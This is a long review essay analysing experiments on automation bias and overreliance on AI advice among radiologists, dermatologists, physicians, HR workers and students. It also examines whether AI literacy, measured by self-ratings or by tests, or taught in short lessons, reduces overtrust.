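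In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. The table shows how often readers rated these scans as unremarkable.

| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
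| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Without AI, the three groups were about equally likely to clear these scans, so differences in unaided skill can't easily explain why the false findings swayed the inexperienced readers so much and the very experienced readers apparently not at all. Perhaps the very experienced readers had better reason to be sure of what they saw. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and nine readers are far too few to settle the question.

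It is also unclear what experts do differently when they avoid overtrusting AI. They might look at the image for longer, or see more in it at a glance. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) reported that Dratsch's team planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists make decisions with AI.

### Residents and a language model's estimates

A more recent experiment used advice from a language model. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

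The residents read 15 invented cases written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case described the imaging findings in words and gave an AI estimate of cancer risk with a short interpretation. Each resident saw some correct estimates and some deliberately wrong ones. For each case, residents gave a BI-RADS score, chose a next step, such as a biopsy, and rated their confidence in the AI estimate from 1 to 5.

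| | Early-stage residents | Advanced residents |
|---|---|---|
| Right next step, AI estimate right | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| Right next step, AI estimate wrong | 45.3% | 89.3% |
| Median confidence in a right estimate | 4 | 5 |
| Median confidence in a wrong estimate | 3 | 1 |

Early-stage residents did much worse when the AI's estimate was wrong, while advanced residents' performance hardly changed. Advanced residents had much lower odds of adopting the AI's wrong recommendation than early-stage residents (odds ratio 0.09). The difference was largest for cancers that the AI wrongly rated as lower risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 48% of these cases, compared with 92% when the estimate was right, so they could have missed many cancers.

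The confidence ratings measure trust directly. Advanced residents were more confident than early-stage residents in correct estimates and less confident in incorrect ones. More training was therefore associated with less overtrust, but not with general suspicion of the AI.

The experiment was probably an easy test for the advanced residents, though. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the findings were written out, so nobody had to interpret an image. A resident who can recognize cancer from a written report would see an obvious contradiction if the AI called the same case low-risk. Dratsch's radiologists had to find the contradicting evidence in the mammogram themselves, which may be why wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced of them.

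The early-stage residents also had gaps in their knowledge unrelated to AI. Even with a correct estimate, they put only 44% of the cancer cases in the right BI-RADS category. With ten residents in each group, a few unusually good or poor ones could have changed the results considerably.

### Experience without better judgement

Experience seems to have brought real skill in these radiology studies, but an experiment on hiring shows that it doesn't always. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, asked people to screen 16 CVs for a job as head of quality management at a car company. Participants had 45 seconds to check each CV against a list of criteria and decide whether the applicant was suitable. Most also saw advice, supposedly from an AI system or a colleague, that was correct for 75% of the CVs.

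The researchers ran the experiment with 370 students and then with 242 human resources workers. The figures for accuracy with advice combine AI and human advice, because the source made little difference.

| | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| Human resources employees | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |

The employees were no better than the students at resisting wrong advice. There were only two possible decisions, so anyone who decided wrongly after wrong advice had made the decision it recommended. The students did this for about 42% of the CVs and the employees for about 44%. People without advice made the wrong decision 32% of the time, so the wrong advice added about 11 percentage points to the students' error rate and 12 to the employees'.

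This is weak evidence that expertise in general doesn't protect people, because the employees weren't much more expert than the students. They averaged only 3.1 years' experience in the field, and half of the students had some experience too. Without advice, the two groups were equally accurate. The task mostly required quick, careful reading, which a career in human resources may not improve. The experiment does suggest that a relevant job doesn't protect people if it hasn't made them better at the decision in question. Cecil and colleagues found the groups so similar that they used students for their three remaining experiments.

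Dermatologists have far more specialised knowledge, but they had nearly the opposite problem. In the 2025 study *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. They rated each one from 0 to 100, saw an AI system's rating and could then revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate, and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions.

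The dermatologists mostly ignored the AI. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). Their overall accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 64.9%, whereas adopting every AI answer would have raised it to 79%.

Wrong advice turned 14.4% of the dermatologists' correct answers into incorrect ones (they kept the other 85.6%), a larger share than the 10.0% of errors that right advice corrected. The scoring partly explains this difference. Ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a small move towards the AI's rating could make a correct answer incorrect but often wasn't enough to make an incorrect answer correct. On average, though, the dermatologists moved their ratings slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice.

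More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less, whether it was right or wrong. The effect through lower trust was tiny, as twenty extra years of experience would reduce the share of their own errors that dermatologists corrected by roughly two percentage points and increase the share of correct answers they kept by about the same amount. This is a change in response bias, and it is harmful when the AI is more accurate than the dermatologist. Dermatologists with more than five years' experience were also barely more accurate without AI than their junior colleagues (64.1% against 63.5%), so they had little extra skill in telling good advice from bad.

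Need for cognition had no detectable effect on how much the dermatologists trusted the AI (p = 0.50) or on how far they moved towards its ratings (p = 0.60). Jones and colleagues found that students high in this trait were slightly harder to persuade, but that difference doesn't seem to carry over to specialists using an image classifier. Dermatologists who enjoy thinking could still be better at noticing the AI's mistakes, even if they trust it as much as anyone else. The dermatologist study can't rule this out because it measured reliance on right and wrong advice together, and separated them only for effects that worked through trust.

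The dermatologists' stubbornness is consistent with earlier research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), in which experts tended to rely on advice too little and novices too much. The paper cites research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

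This pattern may depend partly on when professionals see the AI's answer. The dermatologists gave their own rating before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Dratsch's radiologists saw the AI's suggestion while they were deciding, and wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced more than half of the time. A professional who asks a chatbot before forming an opinion is more like the radiologists.

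### Doctors who had studied AI

All of these professionals knew something about their subject, but the researchers hadn't taught them how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a randomised trial of doctors who had learned about both. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically.

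Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written case descriptions. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) as well as conventional medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, the errors were clinically significant and about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

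Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also recorded how often participants' top diagnoses were correct.

| | Error-free advice | Partly flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
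| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the damage from a flawed recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If physicians in that group did as well as the others on the three patients with sound advice, and the two sets of patients were equally difficult, the averages of 73.3% and 76.1% imply scores of about 62% on both measures for the three patients with flawed advice. They would still have named the right diagnosis more often than not, but they would have been wrong about four times as often as physicians with error-free advice.

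Qazi and colleagues conclude that errors in ChatGPT's advice caused automation bias even in physicians with AI training. The trial shows that these physicians did worse when some of the advice was wrong. It can't show how much of the difference was automation bias, because no group worked without ChatGPT. A physician who spotted and ignored every flawed recommendation would still have had less help than one who received good advice for all six patients, and would probably have scored lower for that reason alone.

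That loss of help could be large. In an earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with similar training diagnosed up to six patients in the same amount of time. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The two trials may have differed in their patients and participants, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. But if unaided physicians would also have scored far below 85% in Qazi's trial, much of the drop may have come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

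The earlier trial also provides some evidence that physicians relied too little on the language model, which scored 11.5 points higher on its own than the physicians who used it. They must have left out or overruled some of its better answers, although a scoring scheme that rewards thorough written reasoning may also have favoured the model.

Qazi's trial also cannot show whether the AI course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points, which would suggest the course helped, or they might have lost the same 14. To find out, researchers would have to assign only some physicians to the course, then give both groups flawed advice. A 2026 trial of behavioural nudges, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also enrolled only AI-trained physicians. Qazi's trial does show that a medical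 degree and 20 hours of AI literacy training are not enough to make a doctor immune to a chatbot's errors, unless the whole difference came from losing the chatbot's correct advice.

### Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of AI

In these studies, knowledge of the subject seems to protect people against wrong advice. In all three radiology experiments, people with more experience or training were better at resisting it. In the two that also report accuracy with right advice, they made at least as good use of it, so they weren't just more suspicious of advice in general. Each experiment is small, but their results are consistent and the differences are large. The hiring and dermatology results don't contradict them, because in those studies the more experienced people were hardly better at the task to begin with. Skill at the particular judgement seems to matter, and years in the profession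 are a poor measure of that skill.

These experiments produced no comparable result for knowledge of AI, partly because they barely tested it. The closest evidence comes from the dermatologist study, in which neither interest in technology nor feeling in control of it predicted trust in or reliance on the AI. Both are self-rated attitudes towards technology in general, and familiarity with machine learning would be a more direct measure. A fair comparison would show the same wrong answers to experts and beginners, with and without AI training.

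Expertise lets a radiologist see that a particular answer is wrong, while knowledge of AI might help someone know when to suspect an answer they can't judge. Either might have helped Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in the Avianca case.

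## Do people who know more about AI overtrust it less?

AI literacy might protect people even on questions they can't answer themselves. For example, a lawyer who knew that chatbots invent precedents could have suspected the fake decision in the Avianca case without knowing any aviation or bankruptcy law. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because researchers measure AI literacy in two ways whose results barely agree.

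### Self-ratings and tests

Most studies ask people to rate their own AI literacy. One widely used questionnaire is the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy, or SNAIL. Its 31 items cover technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application of AI.

People who rate their own knowledge of AI highly may know a lot, or they may just be confident. Beginners are especially poor judges of their own knowledge because they don't know how much there is to know. If a study finds that people with high self-rated AI literacy are surer of their answers, both measures may reflect confidence.

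Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers a questionnaire and a test. In the questionnaire, participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." One of the test's multiple-choice questions asked which of four tasks related to a video game best suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new character designs, since a task such as listing the characters' abilities needs accuracy rather than variety.

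The correlations between self-ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Short, imperfect scales weaken correlations, but the standard correction for this raises the highest figure only to about 0.33. Teachers who said they were good at evaluating AI, the skill most important to measure in a study of overtrust, did hardly any better than others on the test questions about what AI can do (a correlation of 0.10).

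Zhang and colleagues also grouped the teachers by how their self-ratings compared with their test scores. A group of 43 rated themselves highly but scored lower on the test, and a group of 59 rated themselves low despite near-average scores. The researchers then analysed teachers with and without earlier AI education separately, and found a clearly overconfident group only among those who had studied AI (75 of 186, with mild overestimation). This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that AI education is associated with more balanced self-assessment. However, the teachers weren't randomly assigned to study AI, so it is unclear whether the courses made anyone overconfident.

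Tests of AI literacy seem to predict performance better than self-ratings do. The Debrief's *AI Literacy* reports that students who scored higher on the Generative AI Literacy Test did better on a visual analysis task with AI help, whereas their self-ratings on a scale about ChatGPT did not predict performance. But a test can also measure the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues point out that some questions in the Generative AI Literacy Test depend on technical terms such as tokenization (splitting text into the small units that a language model processes). A low score may only mean that someone doesn't know the term, and a person could know what the temperature setting does without knowing that chatbots invent sources.

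### Surveys of overtrust

*Trusting AI Too Much* surveyed 300 South Korean university students who had used AI in their studies. Students with higher AI literacy reported less overtrust, while those with more confidence in their academic abilities reported more.

People probably can't report their own overtrust, because those who think a chatbot is more reliable than it is don't know that they are wrong. A student who admits to never checking ChatGPT's answers might ask it only easy questions, which it nearly always gets right, and so might not overtrust it. A student who claims to check everything might be repeating advice from a course. Since AI courses usually recommend checking, reported caution could rise with AI literacy without any change in behaviour. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to give people right and wrong answers and see which ones they accept.

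Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 American undergraduates about how they use chatbots for academic writing. Of these, 34.3% were "strategic" users, who use AI deliberately and evaluate its output critically, and only 4.5% were "dependent". Students' AI literacy predicted their type of reliance, while their beliefs about AI's usefulness predicted how much they relied on chatbots. The link between literacy and type of reliance is partly due to how they were measured, because the literacy questionnaire also included questions about evaluating AI.

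Hossain noticed a different problem with the outcome measures. Strategic users scored lowest on writing outcomes, apparently because the questions asked what students had achieved *by using AI*. A student who wrote an excellent essay with little help would score badly. A questionnaire on reliance can be misleading in the same way if it counts all use as dependence.

Tully and colleagues have linked lower AI literacy to greater receptivity to AI, meaning willingness to use it. But in the web-search experiment by Yazan and colleagues, more frequent chatbot users rated their own chatbot literacy higher (a correlation of 0.41) and trusted chatbots more (0.33). These findings may not conflict. People who like AI use it more and become familiar with it, so a literacy measure that gives higher scores for familiarity will tend to make literate people look trusting, while a test of their knowledge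 of how AI works and fails might not. Neither receptivity nor general trust is the same as overtrust, since someone can use a chatbot gladly and still check its answers.

### Is a little knowledge worse than none?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, proposed that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people learn more about it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it. People who know a little would rely on it too much, because they think they understand it but don't know its limits. People who know a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserves. The overreliance predicted for people who know a little resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate how good they are at it.

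They tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an adversary. In five practice rounds with feedback, participants got 2.65 right on average, barely better than guessing. They then did ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most of these, participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right.

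The researchers combined three measures into an index of AI background. Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) and experience (having programmed or used AI applications) each counted for 40%, and knowledge, measured by two quiz questions, counted for 20%. The table shows how often their statistical models predict people would switch after a suggestion from the AI.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
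|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to algorithms, people with somewhat more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off at high levels of background. The rates at which people switched answers look low partly because the AI contradicted their first answers only about half of the time. If people switched only when it contradicted them, they switched in about 40% of those cases at the lowest level of background and about 50% at the level where switching was most common.

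With the published coefficients, the combined curve peaks at about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average person scored 0.23, and three quarters scored below about 0.31, so on this curve more background went with more switching for most people. The raw averages peak earlier, near the average score, and then fall. The top end of the curve is much less certain than the rest. The 16% is the curve's value at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score anyone reached, about 0.9, the curve gives roughly 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions fully right, so the survey provides little evidence about people who know AI well.

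Switching is also an ambiguous measure, because it counts right and wrong suggestions together. If a 20% switching rate among people with no background shows aversion, then a 16% rate among the most knowledgeable should show stronger aversion, not appropriate reliance. Only the familiarity results follow the order the theory predicts, in which the most familiar people switch more often than the least familiar but less often than an intermediate group.

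One analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring discrimination. It covers people who got at most two practice rounds right, and compares their switches from wrong to right answers with their switches from right to wrong. As AI background increased, the share of switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Someone who guessed at random and then always followed the AI's suggestion would get 50%. People with more AI background may therefore have been better at sensing when the AI was right, even though they were poor at recognising the aircraft. They could also have started out wrong more often, which would have given them more chances to improve. Few people had a lot of AI background, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

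### ChatGPT and the law-school test

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people know how well they perform when using ChatGPT. In Study 1, 246 people in the United States solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to send ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) at least one message about each. They rated their confidence after every answer. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved and filled in SNAIL, a questionnaire that measures AI literacy.

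Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. Nobody solved more than 16, so the average estimate was higher than the best actual score. ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it. In an earlier study, 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.45 on the same problems.

Many participants seem to have done little more than pass on ChatGPT's answers. When asked how they had used it, 59% described use that the researchers classed as showing a high level of trust, such as copying in the question and accepting the answer. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent more than one message per problem.

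Study 2 repeated the experiment with 452 people, 245 using ChatGPT and 207 working alone, and the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates. On average, the ChatGPT users solved 13.3 problems but estimated 17.1, while people working alone solved 9.7 but estimated 13.6. Even with the bonus, both groups overestimated their scores by almost four problems. ChatGPT raised performance without making people's estimates any more or less inflated.

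The next table shows how the three SNAIL scores correlated with overestimation, the number of problems solved, and metacognitive sensitivity. Fernandes and colleagues measured sensitivity as the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer of their own than in a randomly chosen wrong one. It averaged 0.62 among ChatGPT users in both studies, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first figure in each cell is from Study 1 and the second is from the ChatGPT users in Study 2. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

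| Self-rated AI literacy | Overestimation | Problems solved | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21\*, 0.20\* | −0.06, −0.04 | −0.10, −0.21\* |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10, 0.14\* | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.03, −0.12 |
| Practical application | 0.05, 0.09 | 0.06, 0.12 | 0.05, −0.15\* |

In Study 1, people who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores more. Ratings of critical appraisal and practical skill had no significant relationship with overestimation, and none of the three ratings predicted performance or how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In Study 2, people who rated their technical understanding higher again overestimated more, as did those who rated their critical appraisal higher. People who rated their technical understanding or practical skill higher were also worse at telling their right answers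 from their wrong ones.

The effects are small. In Study 1, people who scored one standard deviation higher on technical understanding overestimated their scores by about 0.8 of a problem more, compared with an average overestimate of 3.5 problems. About four fifths of this difference came from higher estimates and the rest from slightly lower scores. The difference between the correlations for technical understanding (0.21) and critical appraisal (0.10) may also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08 in a rough test).

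### Literate or just confident?

The data don't support the causal claim that Welsch, one of the researchers, made to Aalto University: "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". It isn't even clear that the data measure literacy, because SNAIL is a self-rating. People who rate themselves generously will score high on SNAIL and also give high estimates of their own scores, which alone would produce a positive correlation. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overrate their AI literacy.

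People with higher SNAIL scores were also more confident in their answers during the task, which suggests that a general habit of self-flattery may explain part of the correlation between technical understanding and overestimation. In Study 2, adjusting for that confidence reduces the correlation from 0.20 to about 0.13, based on the published figures. Confidence during the task measures this habit only roughly, so a better measure might reduce the correlation further.

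The researchers gave the SNAIL questionnaire only to the ChatGPT group. Giving it to the people who worked without ChatGPT too would have shown whether those who claimed technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores just as much when no AI was involved. If they did, their beliefs about AI would be very unlikely to be the cause.

We can also infer almost nothing from these results about people who would do well on a *test* of AI literacy. Suppose SNAIL scores correlate with test scores at 0.24, the highest figure among the Taiwanese teachers. Then, even with a correlation of 0.21 between SNAIL scores and overestimation, the correlation between test scores and overestimation could be almost anything from about −0.9 to nearly 1. People with real knowledge of AI could therefore be much more or much less realistic than average.

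The lower sensitivity in Study 2 is harder to explain. People who are nearly certain of everything have less room to show more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, but adjusting for average confidence only weakens the correlation between technical understanding and sensitivity from −0.21 to about −0.17. Some participants may have rated everything highly without much thought, including their knowledge of AI and their confidence in each answer. Or people who think they understand the technology may see less need to examine its answers.

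### Misjudging oneself and accepting wrong answers

Fernandes and colleagues measured how accurately people assessed their own performance, not how often they accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers. One person could copy every answer and guess the resulting score exactly, while another could reject several wrong answers, solve those problems correctly and still guess too high a score. The first person would have better metacognitive accuracy despite relying more on ChatGPT.

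The scores provide some indirect evidence about reliance. If people with more technical understanding had been much better at catching ChatGPT's mistakes, they should have solved more problems, but their scores were no higher. In Study 1, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between technical understanding and score runs from about −0.18 to 0.07. Even at the upper end, someone with one standard deviation more technical understanding would be expected to solve only about a fifth of a problem more out of 20. However, people may have spotted some errors without improving their scores, because they also had to find the right answer.

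The researchers also measured trust directly by asking participants how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would solve alone. Participants guessed 16.5 on average beforehand and 17.7 afterwards, but the actual average was 13.65. A few impossible guesses above 20 seem to have affected the averages. However, the researchers also divided participants into four groups by score, and two of these groups, which appear to have made no impossible guesses, averaged 17.7 and 18.0 afterwards. Participants therefore overtrusted ChatGPT, and using it for 20 problems did not correct this, though they never found out which answers were wrong. The published correlations don't show whether AI-literate people made better guesses about ChatGPT, which would be a much more direct test of overtrust than their guesses about themselves.

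In Shaw and Nave's experiments, having a chatbot raised people's confidence in themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) likewise found that people who relied more on AI advice were afterwards more confident both in the AI and in themselves. Their responses were more detailed, but they didn't check the AI's output thoroughly and missed key information.

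### Does AI reverse the Dunning–Kruger effect?

Aalto University describes the literacy result as a reversal of the Dunning–Kruger effect. This mixes up two separate findings. The effect concerns how people's estimates relate to their actual performance, and Fernandes and colleagues tested that with a statistical model. If a person solves a share $\Phi(\theta)$ of the problems, where $\theta$ stands for their skill, the model says that they will estimate a share of

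$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta + k}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $k$ is a tendency, shared by everyone in the group, to overestimate themselves, and $\sigma$ measures how poorly people know their own skill. When $\sigma$ is 1, estimates follow skill closely but are too high. When $\sigma$ is larger, estimates cluster near the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves far more than strong ones.

In Study 1, the model's estimates for people without AI were $\sigma$ = 1.78 and $k$ = 0.23. With these values, someone who solves 16% of the problems would guess 33%, and someone who solves 84% would guess about 75%. For ChatGPT users, the estimates were $\sigma$ = 1.01 and $k$ = 0.45, so the guesses would be 29% and 92%. Both people would then overestimate their scores, the weaker one by 13 percentage points and the stronger one by 8. In Study 2, $\sigma$ was also lower with AI (1.13) than without it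 (1.53).

The Dunning–Kruger effect therefore mostly disappeared when people used ChatGPT, but it did not reverse. It probably shrank because ChatGPT did much of the work. Scores with ChatGPT were close together (more than half of the participants in Study 1 solved between 14 and 16 problems), so there were smaller differences in performance for people to be unaware of. To show a reversal for AI literacy, researchers would have to find that people who score higher on a *test* of AI literacy overestimate themselves more.

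### When the chatbot is wrong

Two experiments looked more directly at how AI-literate people deal with wrong answers. In the first, the web-search experiment by Yazan and colleagues, each question had four options and half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Afterwards, participants rated their familiarity with seven items related to AI and chatbots, and the researchers called this familiarity chatbot literacy. This is another self-rating, but people may flatter themselves less when they rate their familiarity with specific things than when they rate their general ability.

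The table gives odds ratios for one standard deviation more of each trait or judgement.

| One standard deviation more of | Agreeing with a right answer | Agreeing with a wrong answer | Ending up right when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot literacy | 0.86 (uncertain) | 0.86 (uncertain) | 1.51 |
| Trust in chatbots | 1.72 | 2.03 | 0.69 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.21 | 0.15 | 2.48 |

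Trust in chatbots made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Thinking a question was hard for the chatbot made them less likely to agree with either. These are mostly changes in response bias, meaning how readily people agree regardless of whether the answer is right.

When the chatbot was wrong, people with higher chatbot literacy were more likely to end up with the right answer (p = 0.012). But they were not reliably less likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answer, and they were no more likely to check it. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one. Literacy may have helped mainly by making people who rejected the chatbot's answer more likely to choose the right one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that literacy affects how well people evaluate what they find, not whether they look. That would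 be useful, since checking often fails, as it did with Theta's wrong answers.

The experiment may understate how much literacy helps people reject wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for agreeing with them runs from about 0.62 to 1.20, which is consistent with a moderate benefit. The analysis also held constant how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot. Knowing which questions are hard for chatbots is plausibly part of AI literacy, so this adjustment may have removed some of literacy's benefit from the estimate.

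Whether people checked at all depended mostly on the person rather than the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited non-AI websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit these sites, so a course that teaches people how chatbots work without lowering their trust might not make them check more.

In the second experiment, which was about programming, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, found that AI-literate people took less advice from an AI system. The difference was largest when the advice was bad, but they also took less advice when it wasn't. This looks like a mixture of being better at telling good advice from bad and being more suspicious of AI advice in general.

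An early manuscript of *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* explains how knowledge of AI could help people judge its advice. A programming assistant that can't see a data file has to guess its column names, so it can write code that looks right but refers to columns that don't exist. A user who understands this can suspect a mistake whenever the assistant lacks information it needs, and should also realise that one such mistake doesn't make the assistant useless. The researchers therefore expected AI-literate people to reject more bad advice but to be relatively more willing than others to accept good advice on the next task.

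This is a good description of what AI literacy ought to do, but AI-literate people may also be better programmers, who would notice a made-up column name whatever they knew about AI. The protection would then come from knowing the subject, as it seems to for experienced radiologists. These explanations are hard to separate by comparing people who already differ in AI literacy, but an experiment that taught it to a randomly chosen half of the participants could do so.

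## Does teaching AI literacy reduce overtrust?

Even if people who know more about AI accept fewer wrong answers, teaching others about AI may not have the same effect. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians saw an AI system's treatment recommendations. Those "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a recommended treatment as those "extremely familiar" with it. A course might close that gap, or it might do nothing, because the clinicians who knew machine learning well may have been more independent to begin with.

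Researchers who make comparisons of this kind disagree about who relies on AI too much. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge to do so, whereas *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes people with moderate AI literacy as the best calibrated and very heavy users as the ones at risk. Random assignment avoids the problem. If researchers decide at random who gets a lesson, the two groups should be alike on average in every other respect, including traits that nobody measured, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the lesson. Both groups also have to see both right and wrong answers.

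### A lesson that made pupils warier

Puppart and Aru ran such an experiment with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. All read a short description of ChatGPT and its strengths. The 17 pupils in the control group stopped there, while the other 19 also read about how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write prompts, what mistakes it makes and how to use it wisely. The control group spent an average of 0.9 minutes reading, and the other group spent 4.3 minutes.

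Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Pupils decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose from four other answers.

| | Read the lesson | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers (overreliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers (underreliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
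| Appropriate decisions | 57.2% | 62.5% |
| $d'$ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| $c$ | −0.15 | −0.51 |

The last three rows can be calculated from the first two. Pupils who read the lesson accepted 63.2% of the right answers and rejected 51.3% of the wrong ones, compared with 80.9% and 44.1% in the control group. Half of the answers were right, so each group's share of appropriate decisions is the average of its two percentages.

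Only the difference in underreliance was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Going by these averages, the lesson made pupils more suspicious and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, the experiment was far too small to show that the lesson was useless. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on overreliance runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. For appropriate decisions, the interval runs from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about 7, if the two kinds of error are treated as independent. Puppart and Aru suspect that a larger study would not find a large effect on overreliance, but their data only just make a fall of 27 points unlikely, and a fall that size would roughly halve overreliance. They would have needed about 500 pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 7 points.

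The researchers also excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. This is understandable, but it removed careless readers from only one group, so the comparison was no longer strictly randomized. It probably made the lesson look more effective, since careless readers may also be careless with puzzles.

The lesson may have made pupils reject right answers by making them averse to ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru considered this explanation but thought that general aversion should have reduced overreliance too. Overreliance did fall by 7 points, however, and the gap between that and the 18-point fall in acceptance of right answers could easily be chance. The lesson also warned that ChatGPT sometimes fails at simple mathematical and logical problems. All eight puzzles were of that type, so the warning gave pupils a reason to doubt right answers as well as wrong ones.

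Pupils could not follow most of the practical advice during the test. They had learned to ask the same question several times in different words and to ask for step-by-step reasoning, but they had only a screenshot. They had also learned to look up facts, but the puzzles contained none to look up. They needed practice at inspecting a finished solution. In one puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT's reasoning gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted its conclusion.

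Slowing down wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Pupils who took longer to decide about wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but pupils who took longer over right answers also rejected more of those (0.35).

### How models work, or when they fail

Two earlier experiments with short texts had better results. As Puppart and Aru report, Chiang and Yin (2021) warned people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data, which significantly reduced overreliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) gave people a five-minute text on AI literacy. It reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which suggests that people got better at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones.

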